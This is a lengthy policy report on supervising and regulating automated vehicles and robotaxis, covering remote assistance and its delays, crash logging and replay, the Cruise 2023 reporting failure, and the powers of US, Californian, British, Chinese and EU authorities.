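An earlier warning helps, although drivers also take over more slowly when they get one. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. Extending the warning from 4 to 10 seconds would therefore leave the driver 4.2 to 4.8 more seconds to deal with the hazard. But to give a 10-second warning at 50 km/h, the car would have to predict the problem about 140 metres ahead. It can do this for a mapped exit, but not for a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

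People in experiments also tend to know a request is coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and analysed data from 37 participants. About a minute before each request, the experimenter told the participant to start another task and focus on it until the request came. A driver who has gone hours without a request may respond more slowly.

### Delay in remote driving

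A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands take more time to reach the car. If the driver sees the road half a second late, a car at 50 km/h has already moved about 7 metres. Suppose a child steps into the road, the remote driver takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The car travels 22 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 14 metres for an equally quick driver in the car.

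Variation in the delay matters as well as its length. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that remote driving works better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. With a steady delay of 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h, the car is always 2.8 metres ahead of its position on the screen, and a driver can learn to allow for that. If the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, the car may be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.9 metres ahead.

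Driving slowly makes the problem much smaller. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay. The remote driver can take control only when the car is almost stationary.

Recent experiments provide little evidence about remote driving in traffic. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove a full-size vehicle around a course marked with cones, once with each of three displays. Only five had relevant experience, and the other vehicles nearby were parked. The 18 participants in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) wore vests that vibrated to show where hazards were around a simulated car or drone. They reported the hazards but did not control the vehicle.

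Trials of this size can help designers compare displays, but they cannot show that serious mistakes are rare. Even if all 18 people in a trial avoided a serious mistake, the share of people who would make one could be as high as 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

A remote assistant usually has more time, but can still get a simple question wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

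This differs from the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, in which the software itself decided to move off. Here the car stopped correctly, then moved off because of a person's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered, so stopping was a better decision than those made by the drivers and the assistant.

When the NTSB published this account, it had not determined why the assistant made the mistake. Audacy reported that the NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

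Companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified for some kinds of advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer about a bus's signals, because it requested help with that question.

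A stricter rule would let the car pass only if its software and the assistant both identified the signals as off. Suppose the software misses active signals in 2 percent of cases and the assistant in 1 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss the signals in 0.02 percent of cases, or 1 in 5,000. The true figure would be higher because both rely on the same cameras. The car would also sometimes wait behind a bus needlessly, but that does far less harm than hitting a child.

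Remote assistants are more useful for tasks that don't depend on a single hurried judgement. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had braked by itself, long before the assistant could have helped.

### Staffing, training and location

Aurora (2026) and six other companies wrote to Senator Markey in early 2026 describing how they use remote assistants. The table combines their answers with delay figures that Markey's office collected. The delays are for sending information one way and do not include the time a person takes to respond.

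| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Shift | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | About 9 hours | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work | Up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | 12 hours | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7 hours 45 minutes | No |
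| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not disclosed | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed | No |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. The company said it had never used the tool outside training.

Training also varies between companies. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request before they handle it live, and recertifies them every six months. Its staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Knowledge of local road rules clearly matters, but being based in the United States does not prevent mistakes, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working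 in Michigan. Messages from abroad take an extra tenth of a second, but this is a minor concern because Waymo says an answer takes seconds in total and its cars keep control in the meantime.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Only Waymo gave a staff count in its letter. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles at that time, or about 43 for each of the 70 or so assistants on duty. Human Progress, which favours the technology, contrasts this with an earlier Chinese requirement of about one remote operator for every three vehicles. It takes the ratio as proof that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

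The ratio gives only an upper limit on how often the cars need help. At 30 seconds a request, the assistants could keep up if each of the 3,000 cars asked for help once every 21 minutes. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an assistant answers, which suggests the cars need help less often than they ask.

### Does human confirmation make the cars safer?

Waymo calls confirmation "a helpful safety redundancy" because a car may request it even when the software can proceed confidently. After the blackout, Billy Riggs instead blamed a rule that he said required the cars to have a mobile connection.

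Whether confirmation helps depends on how long the car has to wait for it. Suppose a check at dark traffic signals cuts the chance of a dangerous crossing from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It then takes 20,000 checks to prevent one dangerous crossing. If each answer takes five seconds, those checks add up to about 28 hours of waiting. If assistants are overloaded and each answer takes three minutes, the total rises to 1,000 hours, much of it in places where a stationary car may block an ambulance.

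Waymo's argument is therefore reasonable on an ordinary day, but Riggs's concern becomes stronger as the waits get longer. A car should be able to use a person's answer without depending on it. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if an assistant never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Even this design can cause trouble if a network failure makes hundreds of vehicles pull over at once.

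### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Approval beforehand suits decisions that can wait and that affect many vehicles, such as releasing new software, allowing a fleet onto freeways, or resuming service after a mass stoppage. The approver needs time and also independent information, which the signallers on the Cambrian line lacked.

A veto suits decisions the software can show an operator in advance. A network controller might plan to send traffic down a residential street in five minutes unless an operator objects. The plan has to be safe even if nobody replies, since the operator may be busy. If the controller showed 60 plans an hour, the operator would have only a minute for each, so it should show only the unusual ones. A veto can also work in one direction only. An assistant could tell a car stopped at a school bus to keep waiting, but could not send it on unless the software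 also allowed it.

Braking, steering and individual signal changes happen too fast for people to supervise each one as it happens. People have to set limits in advance, such as the minimum gap between cars or the longest wait at a red light, and the software has to enforce them. Remotely driven vehicles should also have a speed limit low enough to keep them safe during the longest delay in the connection to the driver. Afterwards, people can review serious incidents and a sample of ordinary decisions.

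The assistants' answers need the same review, especially if a company uses them to train its software. Motional says that paths its assistants have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data". If an answer like the one in Austin entered that data unchecked, the software could learn to repeat the assistant's mistake.

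## How can a decision be reconstructed and audited afterwards?

People can review a remote assistant's answer or a car's sudden stop only if someone kept the right records. On the Cambrian line, the system overwrote the logs that could have confirmed that a database was corrupt. Even complete records are of little use to a regulator that receives only part of them, as happened after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage remains undisclosed.

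### What an investigator needs

When a robotaxi brakes too late and hits a cyclist, investigators can estimate the car's speed from the damage. To find out whether the error was in its sensors, its estimate of the cyclist's path, its choice of action or its brakes, they need a separate record of each.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Camera, radar and lidar data | When the cyclist became visible |
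| Software and map versions | Which program made the decision, and which other cars use it |
| The software's estimates | Whether it detected the cyclist, and what it predicted |
| The chosen plan and the rejected options | Whether a safer action was available, and why it scored lower |
| Commands and the vehicle's response | Whether the brakes did what the software commanded |
| Messages with remote staff and the cloud | What information the assistant had, and when the answer arrived |

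The records also need a common clock. If the camera's clock runs 0.2 seconds behind the lidar's, a cyclist moving at 5 m/s appears in two places a metre apart.

A company cannot keep all the data its cars produce. If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second, a fleet of 4,000 cars produces 14,400 terabytes an hour. Cars therefore usually overwrite old data unless an event, such as a collision, triggers a permanent recording. The choice of triggers largely determines which incidents anyone can investigate later.

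### Event data recorders and the UN rules

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The UN rules for these recorders, which EUR-Lex publishes for the European Union, exclude the vehicle's identity, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the recorded data. This protects privacy, but an investigator cannot use the recorder alone to match a crash with the logs of a nearby traffic signal. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a proposal that keeps these exclusions while adapting the rules to vehicles that either a person or software can drive.

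Automated vehicles need a second system, which the UN calls a data storage system for automated driving. According to the UN working group on both kinds of recorder, it is meant to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver (IWG on EDR/DSSAD, 2021). Investigators may also use the data to decide who is liable, but that is not the main purpose.

These records have become more important because the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on companies' safety management, safety cases and on-road monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The rules do not automatically bind US companies because the United States is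 not a party to the 1958 agreement that governs UN vehicle regulations.

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a system that records the times of events such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and starting a fallback. Around a trigger such as a collision, the system also stores a continuous record of vehicle movements and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after.

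Fourteen seconds of recording would have covered the software's errors in the Tempe crash, where Uber's car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It might not cover a police officer's signal at a junction if the car waited 20 seconds before moving off and crashing. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger a recording. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group was still discussing near misses in 2026. The examples in the guidance summary do not include rejected options or messages with remote assistants, although both can be essential for explaining a decision.

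### Replay and counterfactual simulation

In a replay, engineers feed recorded data back into the software that made the decision. In a counterfactual simulation, they change one factor and check whether the outcome changes. The work has five steps:

1. Install the same software and map versions, and restore the software's memory from just before the incident.
2. Feed in the recorded sensor data and messages with their original timing.
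3. Compare the new commands with the recorded ones, and explain any difference before going further.
4. Change one factor and keep the others the same.
5. Repeat the run many times and compare the outcomes.

A reconstruction of the Tempe crash can estimate how the software's one-second pause before braking affected the impact speed. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car, at a constant 40 mph, would have been about 21 metres from the pedestrian. If engineers removed only that pause, and the brakes responded after 0.2 seconds and then slowed the car at 7 m/s², the car would still reach the pedestrian's position, but at about 19 mph instead of 40.

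They could next keep the pause but correct the tracking error, which made the software discard the pedestrian's earlier positions. If the software then identified the emergency 3 seconds before impact, the car would have about 36 metres left after the pause and need 26 to stop, so it would not hit her. On these assumptions, the tracking error contributed more to the crash than the pause did.

If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, its cameras would have had a different view, so the recorded images are no longer enough. Engineers have to generate new sensor data and predict how everyone nearby would have reacted. The further the simulated car departs from the original run, the more the simulation's result depends on those predictions.

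Changing only one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting for a remote assistant at a junction whose exit is blocked. Neither a faster answer nor a clear exit would free the car on its own. An engineer who tests each change separately might conclude that neither problem mattered. Testing likely causes together as well can help avoid this mistake.

### Why a replay can differ from the original run

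The same software can give different commands when it processes the same recording twice. A car runs many programs at once, and a small delay can make the planning program use the previous camera frame instead of the latest one. Replaying the recording on a faster computer may remove the delay that caused the error. The recording may also lack an earlier observation that the software still held in memory.

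Rounding is another source of variation. In a common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which usually makes a tiny difference. But if the software brakes when a score reaches 0.5, a change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 makes it brake.

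Investigators need to run each replay many times. If the original error appears in 30 of 100 replays, a single replay has a 70 percent chance of looking normal, so one clean replay is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If a proposed correction reduces the errors to 2 in 100, that is good evidence that the correction helps under the recorded conditions.

### Explanations from learned models

Some learned driving models can describe their actions in sentences such as "stopping for a cyclist". These descriptions are convenient for passengers and investigators, but they may not identify what caused the stop. The model may have learned to write plausible descriptions of driving scenes using calculations partly separate from those that control the brakes. If a cyclist is present, the description will seem right even if the car stopped because of a shadow.

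Engineers can test the explanation by removing the cyclist from the simulated scene. If the car still stops, the cyclist was not necessary for the decision. They can then restore the cyclist and remove the shadow. The edited scene has to look realistic, because a smudge where the cyclist used to be could make the car stop. Until an explanation passes tests like these, an investigator should treat it as a hypothesis and keep the underlying data.

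### Tracing a jam across a network

Even a perfect log from one car or junction may not be enough to explain a traffic jam. Suppose a robotaxi at junction C waits for a remote assistant, and the queue behind it spills back through junction B to junction A. The log at A records a long green light during which no cars moved, but a broken detector could equally produce that record. The log from a car at B records that it stopped correctly behind another car. The cause becomes clear only when an investigator combines these logs with the robotaxi company's record of the assistant's late answer.

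Working out the order of events from separate logs requires accurate clocks. Suppose system A's log records a change of signal plan at 8:14:05 and system B's records a queue blocking the junction at 8:14:20. The plan change seems to have come first and may have caused the queue. But if A's clock is 30 seconds slow, the change happened at 8:14:35, perhaps in response to the queue. Every system should therefore synchronise its clock to a common standard and record how large the remaining error might be.

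Shared event identifiers connect actions that happened for the same reason. When a car reports a flooded street, the system can give the resulting closure a number. The dispatch software, navigation apps and signal controllers then attach that number to every decision they base on the report. An investigator can use it to tell which cars the closure diverted and which were coming anyway. Since a closure may lead to hundreds of decisions, each decision also needs its own number and a link to the message that triggered it.

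Identifiers show which information a controller used, but not whether a different decision would have prevented the jam. To find out, engineers would have to simulate the morning with, for example, the old signal plan. Drivers might have chosen other routes under that plan, so the result would be less certain than a simulation of a single car's braking.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

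In the Cruise case, the company had the relevant data but did not give regulators a full account. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped.

The woman was harmed further after the second impact. Cruise's software misclassified it as a side collision and started to pull over while she was under the car. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk after a minor collision, but doing so safely required the software to locate the injured person first.

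Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played or tried to play a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review the matter, found that connection problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video, and that staff had not described the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other failings.

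Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which technical trouble with a video cannot explain. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The three payments totalled about $2.1 million, which probably hurt the company far less than losing its permits and regulators' trust.

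### What companies must report in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has governed federal crash reporting since 16 June 2025. It applies when an automated driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash if someone died or was taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed.

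The company must include other crashes in a monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report lesser property damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If another driver bumps a robotaxi from behind, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company doesn't have to report the crash. The order also covers some crashes in which the robotaxi touches nothing, such as when someone alleges that its sudden braking caused two other cars to collide.

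Companies previously had to report serious crashes within one day. According to *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA extended this deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, the agency itself often took several days to follow up, and companies tended to contact it directly about notable crashes. The longer deadline is reasonable, but Cruise's meetings with regulators show that direct contact does not replace a complete written account. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

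The order does not require reports of stoppages without a crash, so it did not cover the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout, except any that led to a collision. It also does not cover an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi, or a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. NHTSA can investigate such events separately, but it first has to learn of them from police, journalists or the company.

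The public also receives less information than the agency does. Companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and all or part of the crash description. These are among the most useful items for outsiders trying to find out whether several crashes had the same cause. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

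Consumer Reports also criticises the rule that a company does not have to report a crash until it receives notice of it. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators called. Ford used data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up that data collection to detect reportable crashes. The loophole matters less for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them throughout a trip. For private cars with Level 2 systems, the NTSB has recommended equipment that automatically notifies the manufacturer of a crash.

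### The number of stalled cars as a trade secret

California collects some of the missing data through companies' quarterly reports to its Public Utilities Commission, which include stoppages of this kind, but Waymo treats its stoppage data as confidential. Axios reported that at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard cited trade secrets when he declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled in the December blackout or to give a timeline.

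Waymo voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. In a footnote to the filing, it limited the disclosure to "this specific instance" and kept its confidentiality claims over its quarterly reports. The public therefore cannot compare that exceptional night with ordinary nights or check whether later software reduced the number of stops.

Waymo has some reason to be cautious about releasing detailed records of every stop, because they could help competitors work out where its cars operate and which situations its software handles badly. The company also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed help during a particular stop unless an expert reviews it. People may also mistake a raw count of stops for the number of stalled cars.

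These arguments support publishing clear definitions and durations more than they support withholding the totals. A citywide count of stops reveals almost nothing about how the software works, and Waymo's disclosure makes it harder to argue that such a count must always stay secret. People who share the road with the cars also have a stronger interest in the count than a competitor does.

### Independent access

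Privacy is a better reason than commercial secrecy for restricting the most detailed records. A robotaxi's cameras film passers-by who never agreed to it, and the start and end of a trip can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they visit. Removing names does not solve the problem, because a few times and places are often enough to identify a person. But a company should not be able to cite its passengers' privacy to stop an investigator from examining a crash.

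Different people need different amounts of detail, so one workable system would have several levels of access.

| Who gets access | What they receive | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Counts and durations of stoppages by area and software version | No individual trips |
| City and emergency services | Live locations of cars blocking traffic | No passenger details |
| Crash investigators and regulators | The complete record and supervised replays | A legal duty of confidentiality |
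| Approved researchers | Searches on a secure computer that they cannot copy data from | Privacy checks on results |
| An injured person | Data and images from their own crash | Blurred images of bystanders |

Supervised replay would let a regulator test a decision without taking the company's source code. The regulator would choose the changes to the scene, the company would run its software on a locked system, and the regulator would keep all the results. The regulator would also need to confirm that the locked system runs the same software version as the car did, because the company could otherwise substitute a corrected version.

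Someone has to preserve the data before a dispute begins. Soon after an incident, the company could calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the regulator. The hash would reveal later tampering but not data that the company had already left out. Automatically copying the data to an independent custodian gives better protection. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists expected requirements for data storage, including a defined storage period, a standard format for authorised users and protection against tampering.

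The NTSB already combines company expertise with public findings. When it investigated the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, it obtained data from the vehicle and made Ford and the local police parties to the investigation. It later published its findings and a docket of evidence. The process took about two years, which is too slow for correcting a fault in a fleet still on the road. For urgent cases, a regulator could receive the full record within days and publish a short factual account while the longer investigation continues.

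## Who can restrict or stop a system, and on what evidence?

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It acted six days after three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, although nobody was hurt. The DMV was using its power to restrict a service that is already running. Regulators can also refuse permission before a service starts, or order changes after someone has been harmed, and each of these decisions requires different evidence.

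### The California order

The California DMV determined that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* normally requires the agency to give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit, which allows driverless service beyond testing. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The DMV's order against Waymo most likely rests on this power, since Potter reports that it changed Waymo's deployment permit.

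A company has five days after receiving such an order to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a state employee the director appoints, decides the case, so the agency reviews its own order.

The DMV based its finding on repeated errors rather than injuries. That is reasonable, because an earlier software update had not stopped the errors, and a car at freeway speed can easily kill a road worker. Waymo's low crash rate is weak evidence against the finding, since the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

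The DMV also cited "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents of 18 May. It is not clear who imposed those restrictions, but it was probably Waymo. In its recall filing, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company attributes the spring limits on freeway driving to its own Field Safety Committee, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* calls the May pause voluntary. Waymo therefore seems to have decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways, a decision the DMV will make this time.

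### What Waymo has to prove

The DMV will review evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Article 3.8 requires the company to submit data on how it has addressed the faults, and the DMV to lift the restriction once satisfied. Article 3.8 sets no pass rate and no deadline for the DMV's decision.

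To be 95 percent confident that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the DMV would need to see Waymo's cars handle about 3,000 closures without an error, by the rule of three. The closures would also have to be different, since 3,000 trips past the same ten would be closer to ten tests than to 3,000. The DMV could get better evidence by choosing some of the test layouts itself and keeping them secret until the test.

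Waymo cannot collect this evidence with driverless cars on California's freeways. Engadget reports that Waymo may test with safety drivers in other states. A safety driver will sometimes take over before the car makes an error, so Waymo would need to simulate what the car would have done next and count a failure whenever the simulated car enters the closure.

The California DMV's ban on Waymo driving on freeways was still in place after the company filed its two recalls on 19 November, according to SlashGear. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, continue to use ordinary streets.

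The DMV could have gone much further, because Article 3.8 lets it immediately suspend any vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system. The November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Read literally, the rule would allow the DMV to take Waymo's whole California fleet off the streets until the company has a final remedy for closed lanes. Banning the cars only from freeways was more proportionate. The rule may discourage companies from reporting a defect before they have a fix, because an early report gives the state grounds to suspend their vehicles.

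### Federal, state and city powers

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, states regulate its use on their roads, and cities run the streets and signals. The table shows how this works in California.

| Body | Before deployment | During operation | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Sets vehicle standards and grants exemptions | Investigates defects and oversees recalls | Can order a recall and impose penalties |
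| California DMV | Issues permits for testing and deployment | Can limit fleet size, roads, hours and weather | Can suspend or revoke a permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Issues permits to carry passengers | Reviews changes to passenger safety plans | Can impose penalties or suspend a permit |
| Cities | Receive notice of the roads, hours and start date | Run signals and can order cars out of emergency zones | Can report incidents to the state |

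Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software must drive. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA does not approve them in advance. Vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals are difficult to certify because many of the standards assume a human driver. In August 2025, NHTSA exempted Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi from several standards for demonstrations on public roads. It also closed an inquiry into whether Zoox had correctly certified the vehicle as compliant. To use such a vehicle commercially, a company needs a broader exemption, which federal law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year.

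The question of certification has come up again with Tesla's Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened its inquiry one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. The outcome will also affect whether the car is allowed in California, because Article 3.8 admits a vehicle without manual controls only if it meets every applicable federal standard or has a federal exemption.

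NHTSA can act on little evidence once a vehicle is on the road. It opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles after a single crash with one injury (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But a recall does not necessarily take cars off the road. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads, they could keep driving even though the company had only an interim remedy. NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

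In California, companies must test their vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for deployment. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have received permits to test without one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a safety case and, for cars, 50,000 miles of testing at each stage.

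That distance is weak evidence of safety on its own. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would still have about a 39 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore bases its decision mainly on the safety case and its own judgement. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

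A company must apply to the DMV again before it adds a new type of road, area or vehicle model, extends its hours of service, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. New software is not on this list, so the update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses would not have needed the DMV's approval in advance, although it changed the cars' behaviour far more than an extra hour of service would.

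The Public Utilities Commission makes a separate decision about passengers. In August 2026, it approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, after the DMV had approved both (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). A company doesn't need approval from cities and only has to notify them of where and when its cars will drive.

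### California's emergency rules

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 gave cities some power over robotaxis. Emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a geofencing message, which marks an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. Since 1 July, companies have also had to certify that trained staff will answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and can immobilise a car, move it as directed or let an emergency worker move it.

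These rules address several of the failures during the San Francisco blackout. Under them, Waymo would have had until 5:34 pm to instruct its cars after the city asked companies at 5:32 to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers should no longer face long waits on the phone. But the two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so cars may take longer to leave, and Article 3.8 sets no time limit for moving a car that is blocking a fire engine. A car in gridlock or without a mobile connection may be unable to comply. Companies also have 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so a city has to arrange this well before an emergency.

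In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). In Arizona and Texas, officers can cite the vehicle's registered owner. Since July, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a danger to others.

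Article 3.8 sets no fine for these notices, and the Teamsters union has compared them to a "courtesy note". They are more useful as evidence, because a notice allows the DMV to demand video, sensor data and the software version. A series of similar notices could also support a restriction before anyone gets hurt.

### National rules or local control?

In July 2026, a proposal in Congress called for national standards on emergency access to automated vehicles. Emergency access is one of the strongest reasons for uniform rules, because a firefighter who has to move a robotaxi should not need to learn a different procedure for every company and state. Uniform rules also spare manufacturers from building a different version of a car for each state, and they protect people where governments lack the staff to review a safety case.

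The case for local control is that local officials know which streets lead to the hospital and learn of problems first. California restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident. The federal recall came eight days later, and only because Waymo filed it. If Congress had reserved such decisions for NHTSA, the cars might have stayed on the freeways longer.

Local decisions can also have national effects. The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. People who favour uniform rules can object that one state in effect set policy for Arizona, Florida and Texas. However, Waymo chose to extend the pause to those states, where its cars were running the same software.

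The two approaches can work together if each covers the decisions it suits. National rules could set the equipment, the emergency controls and the format of data and geofencing messages. States and cities could decide how many cars may operate, and where and when. Cities would need to justify their limits with evidence, because otherwise they could use those limits to protect local taxi firms from competition.

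### China, Britain and Europe

After Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, Chinese authorities froze new licences and later resumed issuing them. A licence freeze prevents fleets from growing while officials investigate, which is useful if larger fleets cause worse stoppages. A freeze alone does not remove cars that already have permission to drive. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu had corrected it before licensing resumed.

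Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called an authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how a vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation and impose fines. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons.

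The Act also creates independent inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to establish blame. This should make it easier for engineers to speak openly, as in rail and air accident investigations. The inspectors can also examine causes that no single company would look for.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the approval is valid in every member state. An outside body therefore checks the evidence before sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU has specific approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which originally covered only small production runs. Member states still decide whether and where a driverless service may operate. If approved vehicles prove dangerous, authorities can require corrections, restrict sales or order a recall,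 and the European Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Countries that apply the new United Nations rules on fully automated driving can recognise one another's approvals. Such an approval, like an EU one, determines whether a vehicle may be sold, but not how many robotaxis a city can accommodate.

### Traffic control under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The supplier must design the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the organisation that uses the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, resist over-relying on it, override its output and stop it.

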